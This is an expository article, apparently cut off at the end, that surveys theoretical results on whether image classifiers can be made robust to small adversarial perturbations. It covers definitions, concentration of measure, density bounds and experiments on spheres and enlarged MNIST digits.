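# Impossibility results for adversarially robust learning and the assumptions behind them

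## What adversarial examples are, and four explanations for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the subject with the standard illustration, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. Work on evading classifiers is more than twenty years old, but interest took off after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported the weakness in deep image networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) recount in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that researchers have proposed many defences since, and that stronger attacks broke a good number of them.

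Since 2018, theorists have tried to prove that the weakness is unavoidable. Some of their theorems are based on the geometry of high-dimensional space, others on the amount of data or computing time that robustness would require. Critics reply that real data does not meet the conditions of these theorems, and that robust classifiers exist but current methods fail to find them. Much of the dispute is about what to assume about data and, to a surprising extent, how to define an adversarial example.

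### Inputs, distances and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a colour image, the input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Its images are 32 × 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. An attack moves a point a short distance into the region for a wrong label.

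A norm measures the length of a change to the input, and two norms are common here. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the greatest length the adversary may use.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, sets the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Pixel values from 0 to 255 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 brightness levels, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the adversary change a single number by half the range, about 127 levels, or every number by about 2.3 levels. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every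 number by the full 8 levels covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, because for a fixed change per number the ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of the dimension.

The robust error of a classifier h is the probability that it errs on a random input after the worst change the budget allows:

robust error = Pr over (x, y) of [ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives h(x + δ) ≠ y ]

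Here x is the input, y its correct label and δ the change. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Nobody can compute either exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that with these norms the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Researchers instead run attacks and count how often they fail. An attack may fail because it is weak, so this count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods prove that no allowed change can alter a given answer, and they give a lower bound that is often far below the true value.

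### Three definitions that can disagree

The formula compares the answer on the changed input with the label of the original. Definitions in the literature differ on what to compare, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three versions. Below, x′ is the changed input and c is the function that gives the true class.

- **Changed prediction:** h(x′) differs from h(x), the classifier's own earlier answer.
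- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) differs from c(x), the true class of the original. Benchmarks use this one.
- **Error region:** h(x′) differs from c(x′), the true class of the changed input. The adversary has pushed the input to a place where the classifier is really wrong.

A one-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a number is truly "high" from 5 upwards and "low" below that. A classifier wrongly puts the cut-off at 6. The adversary may shift a number by up to 0.5.

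Take 4.7. The adversary shifts it to 5.1, which is truly high but which the classifier labels low, so this is an error-region example. Yet the classifier labelled 4.7 low too, and low is correct for 4.7, so the other two definitions do not count it. Now take 5.2, which is truly high and which the classifier gets wrong before anyone touches it. It counts under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions with no shift at all. Under the changed-prediction definition it does not count, since no allowed shift reaches 6 and the answer stays "low" throughout. The share of all inputs that have an adversarial example comes out differently each time:

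| | Changed prediction | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 6 (some errors) | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Cut-off at 5 (no errors) | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The bottom row matters most for what follows. A classifier that agrees with the truth everywhere has no error region, so no adversary can move an input into it, whatever the perturbation budget. Under the other two definitions, this classifier still has adversarial examples. Shifting 5.2 to 4.8 changes its answer from high to low. The new answer is correct, but it differs from both the original prediction and the original input's label.

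Diochnos and colleagues also consider a less artificial case where inputs are strings of random bits and the true label is 1 when a certain set of bits are all 1. Suppose the true label depends on 5 bits, but the learned rule requires 100 bits to be 1. By their formulas, an adversary needs to flip about 50 bits on average to change the prediction, but at most 6 to reach an input that the rule gets wrong, so the classifier can look very robust or very fragile depending on the definition.

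The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide if small changes never alter the true class. The changed-prediction definition coincides with them if the classifier is also right on every original input. Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate classifier and a small budget, which is why *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the three definitions as almost equivalent in practice. Croce and colleagues likewise rely on budgets that should leave the true label unchanged.

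Sometimes a change within the budget does alter an image's correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by hand, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. People who then labelled the altered images read a different digit in 88% of cases. One classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of that size could move it from the original, correct label. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even when the digit had changed. This is an extreme case, because 0.4 is more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but the problem also occurs at the smaller budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*,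 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate from a small human study that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label.

So a theorem about one kind of adversarial example may not apply to another. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that mixing the definitions has produced claims that seem to contradict each other but don't.

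### Learning from examples

A learning algorithm, or learner, receives labelled training examples and outputs a classifier, usually from a class fixed in advance, such as all neural networks with a given architecture. A learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given error with high probability.

For ordinary learning, where nobody tampers with the inputs, that number depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The cut-off rules in the last example have VC dimension 1. For any single point, one cut-off labels it high and another labels it low, but with two points, no cut-off can label the smaller one high and the larger one low. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and picking the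 classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the training set requires nearly the minimum number.

The robust版 of this recipe, robust empirical risk minimisation, picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. A training example counts as a robust error if any allowed change to it would make the classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training approximates this in practice by attacking each training image as training proceeds and adjusting the network to label the attacked versions correctly. A common version takes ten attack steps per image. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this means each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

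The robust recipe does not always work as well as the ordinary one, because of a difference between proper and improper learners. A proper learner must output a classifier from the given class, while an improper learner may output anything, such as a majority vote among several members of the class. Requiring a proper learner does little harm in ordinary learning, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that it can make robust learning impossible, even at VC dimension 1.

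The construction starts from a set of well-separated points, all labeled "plus". Every classifier in the class labels everything "plus" except a few bad spots, each within the perturbation budget of one of the points, and no two classifiers share a bad spot. A proper learner must output one of these classifiers. Its training examples let it rule out classifiers with bad spots near the points it has seen, but not those with bad spots near other points. For any number of examples, there is a class of this kind on which every proper learner has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust error. A majority vote among three of these classifiers avoids the problem, because at most one of the three is wrong at any spot.

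The same paper gives an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, though its guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in that dimension. In 2026 Montasser, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and independently Hanneke and Shaeiri reduced the number to the same order as for ordinary learning, by running the robust recipe on many random subsamples and taking a vote. Montasser also shows that for some classes the number of runs must be exponential in the VC dimension. Classes where proper learners fail may be rare. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a condition under which a proper learner suffices, and expresses the belief that most natural classes meet it.

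### Four explanations

Why, then, were all known classifiers vulnerable? Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possibilities, each of which assumes that the ones before it are false:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but the computation is intractable.
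4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

To establish the first explanation, a theorem must fix a data distribution and a budget and show that every function from inputs to labels has high robust error, including functions that no one could write down or train. Under the error-region definition this is false, because the true labelling is itself a function and has no error region. The theorem must therefore assume that the classifier has some error to begin with, or use one of the other two definitions. Bubeck and colleagues count human vision as evidence against this explanation, since people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors. Their point is fair, but the 10% figure above weakens it a little for the CIFAR-10 budget, because people disagreed with the original labels even though the attacks targeted a network.

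A theorem for the second explanation must show that a robust classifier exists and that every learner fails to find it when given fewer than some number of examples. The theorem has to cover a family of possible distributions and show that a small sample is not enough to identify which one the learner faces. If there were only one known distribution, a learner with the right answer built in would need no data. The theorem should also show that ordinary learning on the same family takes far fewer examples, because otherwise the difficulty does not come from robustness.

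For the third, a theorem must allow that a robust classifier exists and that there is enough data to learn it, then prove that no fast algorithm can do so. Proving that a problem has no fast algorithm is notoriously hard, so researchers either assume that some well-studied problem is hard and build on that, or restrict how the algorithm may use the data. Bubeck and colleagues favour this explanation and restrict the algorithm. They use a specially built learning task in the statistical query model, where an algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples.

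Establishing the fourth explanation requires a positive result, an algorithm that provably or demonstrably reaches low robust error with practical amounts of data and computation. No impossibility theorem could establish it, but theorems showing that a particular training method or network size leads to fragile classifiers are compatible with it, because they don't rule out that another method or a larger network would do better.

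The four explanations are mutually exclusive only for a given task and perturbation budget. If the budget is large enough to turn inputs of one class into inputs of another, robust classification in the corrupted-instance sense is impossible, whichever explanation holds for smaller budgets.

A theorem about every classifier is much stronger than one about a training method, and Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference. Gilmer and colleagues had trained neural networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in high dimension, one of radius 1 and one of a larger radius R, and found adversarial examples near most points. The trained networks were responsible for this failure, not high dimension alone, because a robust classifier exists for the same data. It measures the distance from the centre and puts its cut-off halfway between the two radii, so it makes no errors on this data,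 and no ℓ2 change shorter than (R − 1)/2 can change its output.

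## The case that no classifier can be robust: the proof for spread-out data

The two concentric spheres allow a robust classifier because each class lies on its own thin shell, with a gap between them. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead studied classes that spread out over the whole space of possible inputs. They proved that in high dimension, small changes to such inputs can make any classifier fail on nearly all points of every class except perhaps one. Because the result covers every possible classifier, it supports the first explanation on Bubeck and colleagues' list, that no robust classifier exists.

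### Concentration of measure

The sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to 1. The coordinates are interchangeable, so at a random point each squared coordinate averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018. If one coordinate measures height above an equator, almost every point on the sphere is therefore within a few hundredths of that equator. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so this holds for every equator, as Klartag (2025) points out in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*.

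Now take the half of the sphere below the equator and add every point within a distance ε of it. The enlarged set is the ε-expansion of the half-sphere. In three dimensions an expansion of 0.1 adds a narrow band, but in 3,072 dimensions it takes in practically everything:

| Dimension n | Share of the sphere within 0.1 of a half-sphere |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 3,072 | all but about 15 billionths |

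These figures follow from a formula in Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, which adds up thin slices parallel to the equator. A slice at an angle θ above the equator is a sphere with one dimension fewer and a radius of cos θ, so its size relative to the equator is cos θ to the power n − 2. At θ = 0.1 the radius is 0.995, half a per cent less than at the equator. That reduction applies in each of 3,070 dimensions, so the slice's size relative to the equator is 0.995 to the power 3,070, or about 0.0000002.

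The table illustrates concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions: for any set of substantial probability, almost every point lies close to that set. The table covers only half-spheres, but the region that a neural network labels "cat" can have any shape. Extending the argument to other shapes requires an isoperimetric inequality, which is a lower bound on how much a set grows when one adds all points within a given distance of it. The familiar version in the plane is that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. Paul Lévy proved the counterpart for the sphere, where a round cap grows the least of all sets that cover the same share of the surface. A set with scattered patches or a ragged edge has more boundary, so it grows faster.

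The cap that covers half the sphere is a half-sphere, so in 3,072 dimensions, all but about 15 billionths of the points lie within 0.1 of any set that covers half the sphere. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so 0.1 is about 7% of the typical distance between inputs.

### The theorem on the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues describe each class by a probability distribution over the sphere and restrict only its peak density. The density cap V is the highest density the class reaches, relative to an even spread over the sphere. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has V = 10. A class that is denser in some parts of its region has a higher V than one spread evenly over the same region.

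The classifier labels every point on the sphere. The proof starts with a class, say cats, that receives at most half of the sphere, and has four steps.

1. The points that the classifier does not label "cat" cover at least half the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of those points is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere, so it covers nearly everything.
3. A cat is safe only if the classifier labels it "cat" and no point within ε of it has a different label. Safe cats must therefore lie outside the expansion, in the tiny part of the sphere that remains.
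4. The density of cats is nowhere more than V times the even spread, so the probability that a random cat lands in the remaining part is at most V times that part's share of the sphere.

A random cat is unsafe if the classifier gets it wrong, either straight away or after some change of length at most ε. With an explicit bound for the half-sphere, the probability of this is at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

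This is the robust error on cats under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the new label with the class the point came from. Distance here is measured along the surface of the sphere. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances between two points are never greater than this distance, so the bound holds for them too.

The proof applies equally to a classifier that labels every point correctly, even though such a classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

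### How spread out a class has to be

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1 − V × 1.3×10⁻⁷. A class with V = 10⁶ is therefore unsafe with probability at least 87%. At V = 10⁷ the bound is negative, so it places no limit on robustness.

The constant is looser than it needs to be. Shafahi and colleagues took theirs from a 1986 book, but Aubrun and colleagues give a sharper estimate of about 1.5×10⁻⁸ for the remaining part of the sphere, which is nine times smaller. With that figure, the bound is still 85% at V = 10⁷ and falls to zero near V = 7×10⁷.

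Under both limits, a class can occupy only a millionth of the sphere and nearly all of its members remain unsafe, but a millionth is not very small in 3,072 dimensions. Reducing the volume by a factor of 10⁷ takes a reduction of only about 0.5% per dimension, because 0.9948 multiplied by itself 3,072 times is about 10⁻⁷. The sharper limit of 7×10⁷ corresponds to about 0.6%. About the same half per cent appeared in the slices. Safe points occupy almost no volume because a small loss repeats in every dimension, and a class that takes a similar loss in every dimension can fit into the volume that remains.

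Suppose cats are spread evenly over all points more than 0.1 above the equator, and dogs over all points more than 0.1 below it. Each class then has a V of about 7×10⁷. A classifier that separates the classes at the equator labels every cat and dog correctly, and no change of length 0.1 or less alters any of those labels. So no proof could extend the theorem past that value of V.

### The same argument for images

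An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in the unit cube, which Shafahi and colleagues consider a more realistic setting than the sphere. The sets that grow least in a cube have no simple description, so the proof uses the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).

Lists of n independent standard normal numbers have their own isoperimetric inequality, and the sets that grow least are those on one side of a flat cut. Replacing each number with its percentile, as a fraction between 0 and 1, turns such a list into a uniformly random point of the cube. This conversion shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, so a step of ε in the cube enlarges a set at least as much as a step of 2.5ε enlarges the corresponding set of normal lists.

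Writing U for the density cap on the cube, a class that receives at most half the cube is unsafe with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

for ℓ2 changes of length ε, and the same expression applies to ℓ∞ changes. The theorem as Shafahi and colleagues printed it has 2π in the exponent instead of π. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note the error and correct it. It comes from a formula for the tail of the bell curve in the appendix, which lacks a factor of one half.

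The dimension n matters even though it does not appear in this bound, because distances in the cube grow with it. Klartag calculates that two random points in the cube are typically √(n/6) apart. If the budget grows at the same rate, which keeps the average change per pixel constant, the exponential term shrinks towards zero very quickly. For CIFAR-10 the typical distance would be 22.6. The benchmark's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only about 2% of that, compared with 7% in the sphere example.

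At ε = 0.5 the bound is 1 − 0.145U. A class spread evenly over the entire cube has U = 1 and is unsafe with probability at least 85%. But if ten classes occupy separate regions, at least one of them occupies a tenth of the cube or less, so its U is at least 10 and its bound is below zero. For the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the bound is 1 − 5.1U, which is below zero for every class because U is never less than 1.

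There is a tighter form for a class that receives only a small share f of the cube. Let Q(z) be the probability that a standard normal number exceeds z, and let α be the value that it exceeds with probability f. The class is then unsafe with probability at least 1 − U · Q(α + √(2π)ε). This makes a large difference when there are many classes, since at least one of m classes must receive 1/m of the cube or less. The table gives the guaranteed share of unsafe points, assuming that each class spreads evenly over its own region:

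| | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple form, U = 10 | none | none |
| Tighter form, 10 equal classes (f = 0.1, U = 10) | 94% | 13% |
| Tighter form, 1,000 equal classes (f = 0.001, U = 1,000) | 99% | 23% |

The results for ℓ∞ remain weak, and a better proof would not strengthen them much. Suppose the true class depends only on whether the first number in the image is above or below 0.5, and that the images otherwise fill the cube evenly. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can move an image across the cut-off only if its first number is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of about 6.3% of each class. The tighter form, with f = 0.5 and U = 2, also gives 6.3%. By contrast, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the adversary change that one number by 0.5, so every image is unsafe.

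Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for adversaries who may change only a few of an input's n numbers, but by any amount. If the adversary may change k of them, a random input from the class is unsafe with probability at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). For images of CIFAR-10 size and U = 10, changing 153 of the 3,072 numbers is enough to defeat the classifier on at least 99% of the class.

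Guaranteeing that a class contains at least one adversarial example requires weaker assumptions than guaranteeing that most of its points have one. The class only has to occupy at least ½ · exp(−πε²) of the cube, which is 23% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. As the budget grows, the required volume becomes tiny. When ε equals the cube's full diagonal, the class only has to fill a small cube with sides of 0.043. But that budget would let the adversary turn any image into any other, and Shafahi and colleagues warn that the existence of a guarantee doesn't mean the change is small.

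### The assumptions

The proof assumes that the class's density has a finite upper bound, that the classifier labels every point of the sphere or cube, and that it assigns at most half of that space to the class.

The last assumption excludes very little, because at most one class can receive more than half of the input space. A classifier could be robust on that class by misclassifying inputs from the others. For example, a classifier that labels every input "cat" is perfectly robust on cats but gets every other class wrong.

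Labelling every point is a stranger requirement, since most points in the cube look like television static. A classifier could instead reply "don't know" to anything that does not resemble a photograph. Shafahi and colleagues list this among the ways to escape their theorems, but add that the adversary could then push photographs into the "don't know" region. If a refusal counts as a failure, the proof still applies, with "don't know" as one more label.

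The remaining condition, the density cap, is much more restrictive than it looks. With the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and a tenth of the cube, the tighter form of the bound gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 180. A class of 32 × 32 colour images would far exceed that limit if it were perfectly even except that none of an image's 3,072 numbers ever took the highest of its 256 brightness levels. The class would fill 255/256 of the range in every dimension, and therefore only about one part in 166,000 of the cube, so its U would be about 166,000. Larger budgets allow a higher U, but not a much less even class. At ε = 10, which Shafahi and colleagues use for their example pictures, the simple form still gives a guarantee for a U of up to about 10¹³⁸. For 224 × 224 colour images, which have 150,528 numbers each, this means the range that the class fills can shrink by only about 0.2% in each dimension.

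If the images in a class obey any exact rule, such as two pixels always having the same value, the class has no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every number before attacking the images, which gives the class some volume and makes U finite, but not necessarily small. Noise of up to 8/255 either way covers about 6% of a number's range, so each number that is the same in every image of the class still divides the volume by about 16. Ten such numbers raise U to about 10¹². For real image classes, the volumes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated put the bound far below zero.

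The theorem also implies that a robust classifier can exist only if every class that receives at most half the space has a high enough density cap. The labels a careful person would give also count as a classifier under the theorem, so if people nearly always keep their answer after any change within some budget, photographs cannot be as evenly spread as the proof requires for that budget. This makes Bubeck and colleagues' appeal to human vision more exact, but it depends on how stable people's answers are under the worst allowed change, which is hard to test.

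Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that adversarial examples exist. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that these examples might still be too hard for an adversary to compute.

### Enlarged digits

To separate the effect of dimension from the effect of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel of the 28 × 28 images with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the images are 56 × 56 and have four times as many dimensions, but show the same digits. Networks with ordinary training were far easier to fool on the enlarged images.

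They then proved that enlarging the digits does not change how robust the best possible classifier can be, provided that the ℓ2 budget grows with the image. Every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε with probability at least p if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε with probability at least p.

The proof converts a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. Someone with a robust classifier for large digits can use it on a small digit by enlarging the digit first. Enlarging copies each changed pixel b² times, which multiplies the ℓ2 length of the change by b, and the classifier can withstand a change of that length. Someone with a robust classifier for small digits can likewise use it on large ones by averaging each block, which divides the length of any change by at least b. Unlike the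 bounds for the cube, this argument needs no density cap, so it applies even though images made of blocks of identical pixels have no volume in the larger cube.

So the ordinary networks did worse on larger digits because of their training, not because of the dimension itself. The results of adversarial training fit this explanation. Networks trained this way on 56 × 56 digits withstood changes of about twice the length that those for the original digits did, and the length about doubled again for 112 × 112 digits.

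Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072), yet networks were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to neighbouring pixels in a digit being nearly always alike, which packs the digits into a small part of the cube and makes U large. Photographs vary more and have a smaller U. They conclude that the data distribution, rather than dimension alone, determines how vulnerable classifiers must be. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the dataset, the norm and the strength of the adversary, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

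The scaling theorem holds, but the comparison with CIFAR-10 is only suggestive. Shafahi and colleagues did not measure U for either dataset, and digits differ from photographs in many other ways. Results for trained networks also don't establish a limit for all classifiers, since a better classifier may exist.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the test with enlarged digits inconclusive because it is so simple. Copying pixels adds no detail, whereas a real photograph contains more detail at higher resolution. They therefore shrank large images from three collections: food, vegetable seeds and AI-generated pictures. They measured the mean squared change per number that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This figure fell by a factor of roughly 6 to 20, depending on the collection, between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. It would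 have stayed the same if the scaling of the enlarged digits had carried over. Higher resolution made these networks easier to fool, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra detail from that of the networks' shortcomings.

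## The same case for other data: generated images and classifiers with some error

Real image classes fill far too little of the cube to meet Shafahi and colleagues' density cap. Several other proofs from 2018 replace the cap with other assumptions. Most assume the classifier makes a few mistakes on ordinary inputs, and show that in high dimension nearly every input is close to a mistake, even when mistakes are very rare. One proof, for images from a smooth generator, also covers perfect classifiers.

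### Rare errors on two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, used data from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Half of the points came from the inner sphere, which had a radius of 1, and half from the outer sphere, which had a radius of 1.3. The surface of a sphere has no volume in the space around it, so the density cap of each class is infinite.

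They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors with an attack that moves a point in small steps towards a wrong answer and returns it to its own sphere after each step. The point's true class never changes, so a wrong answer counts under both the corrupted-instance and the error-region definitions.

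The attack started from random points on the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. That is a short distance, since the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers trained the same kind of network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors.

How can a network be right 20 million times in a row and still have errors near everything? Gilmer and colleagues answered this with a simpler network whose boundary they could write down. After a rotation of the coordinates, it labels a point z "inner" if

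α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

The boundary is an ellipsoid, and training sets the 500 coefficients α. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. If a coefficient exceeds 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis, and if one falls below 0.59, the ellipsoid extends past the outer sphere.

At a typical point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. Coefficients that are too high cancel others that are too low, and the label is correct as long as the average is right. An adversary can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the allowed range. With a million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, although more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. With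 50 million training points, all 500 were within it, and the network had no adversarial examples.

Even when Gilmer and colleagues set all the coefficients correctly and then continued training, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training lowers an average penalty, which can keep falling while a few coefficients drift out of range.

### How the error rate limits the distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every classifier on this data. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, for a given μ, the errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap around a pole. In high dimension, nearly all points lie close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the sphere extends almost to the equator.

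The height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap that covers a share μ therefore starts at a height of z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability μ. The average point is at height zero, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z / √n

With an error rate of 0.1% in 500 dimensions, z is 3.09 and √n is 22.4, so the distance is about 0.14, a tenth of the typical distance between two points on the sphere. No arrangement of the errors can make it larger. Reducing the error rate raises this limit very slowly. At one error in a million the limit is 0.21, and raising it to 0.28, twice the original value, takes an error rate below one in a billion.

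The researchers compared this limit with results from 60 trained networks, from the ellipsoid network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. The network with no errors in 20 million tests seems to have fallen a little short of it. Its error rate on the inner sphere was very probably below 3 in 10 million, which would make the limit at least 0.22, and the attack found an average distance of 0.18.

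Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this data, a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. Bubeck and colleagues reply that the number of errors can be zero. With these radii, their rule based on the distance from the centre withstands every ℓ2 change shorter than 0.15.

The reply is consistent with the theorem, which uses the error-region definition and puts no limit on a perfect classifier. A learner also doesn't need to know the rule in advance. The ellipsoid network reached a perfect solution from examples alone, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that uses distances between training points. In high dimension, two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one on each about 1.64. If the learner links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above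 1.41, the inner points form one large cluster and the outer points stay isolated.

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a similar theorem could hold for the MNIST digits. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and imagined a classifier that errs only on the 1% of images farthest along it. The average ℓ2 distance from a test image to that error region is 6.59. The average was 1.3 for an ordinary network with 0.7% error and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with 1.4% error. The 5.0 figure may be too high because attacks can miss the nearest error.

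So no theorem about MNIST can derive a distance below 6.59 from a 1% error rate alone, and ordinary networks could become much more robust without becoming more accurate. Unlike a sphere, which is the same in every direction, digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that proves nothing about real images.

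### Any data with concentration of measure

Little in the argument is specific to spheres. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended it to every distribution that has concentration of measure, for any way of measuring distance. They describe a distribution by its concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie more than b away from a set containing at least half of them.

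Suppose a classifier's error rate μ is larger than α(b₁). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If they did not, at least half of all inputs would be farther than b₁ from every error. All but a share α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of that half, and since μ is larger than α(b₁), these would include some errors. This contradicts the assumption that every input in that half is farther than b₁ from every error.

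Once the expanded error region covers half of the inputs, the definition of α applies to it. Expanding the region by a further distance b₂ then covers all but at most a share α(b₂) of the inputs. A total budget of b₁ + b₂ can therefore turn a small error rate into near-certain failure.

How large this budget is depends on how fast α falls. In a normal Lévy family, named after Paul Lévy, it falls very fast as the dimension n grows:

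α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n)

Here k₁ and k₂ are constants that do not depend on n, and distances are scaled so that the typical distance between inputs does not grow with n. For an adversary to succeed on all but a share γ of inputs, it is enough for the budget to exceed

( √ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ) ) / √(k₂n)

For any fixed error rate, however small, this shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n. The error rate matters little because it enters only through the square root of a logarithm. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many normal Lévy families, including points spread evenly on a sphere, in a ball or in a cube, Gaussian data, and random rotations.

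Their list also covers every product distribution under Hamming distance. In a product distribution, each position of the input is drawn independently of the others. The positions can hold any kind of value and can follow different distributions. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of positions where they differ. If inputs have n positions and the classifier's error rate is μ, a result of Talagrand implies that all but a share of at most exp(−b²/n)/μ of inputs lie within b changes of the error region. For inputs with 3,072 positions and a classifier with 1% error, 169 changes are enough for an adversary to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. With 0.1% error, 189 changes are enough.

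Independence is a strong assumption for images, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike, but it is a standard one for the examples in a training set. Mahloujifar and colleagues use it to prove a result about poisoning, where the adversary tampers with the training data but not the test input. Suppose a deterministic learner trained on 50,000 random examples gets a particular test input wrong for 1% of such training sets. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise that share to 99% by replacing about 680 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

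The main theorem uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. This limits what the theorem shows about robust classifiers in general, but it matters less for trained ones, which nearly always have some error. Mahloujifar and colleagues left for later work the question of whether photographs have enough concentration of measure for the theorem to apply.

### Dohmatob's transport inequality

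*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) derives the sphere result and several others from a single condition on each class. The condition compares two measures of how far a distribution Q is from the class's distribution P.

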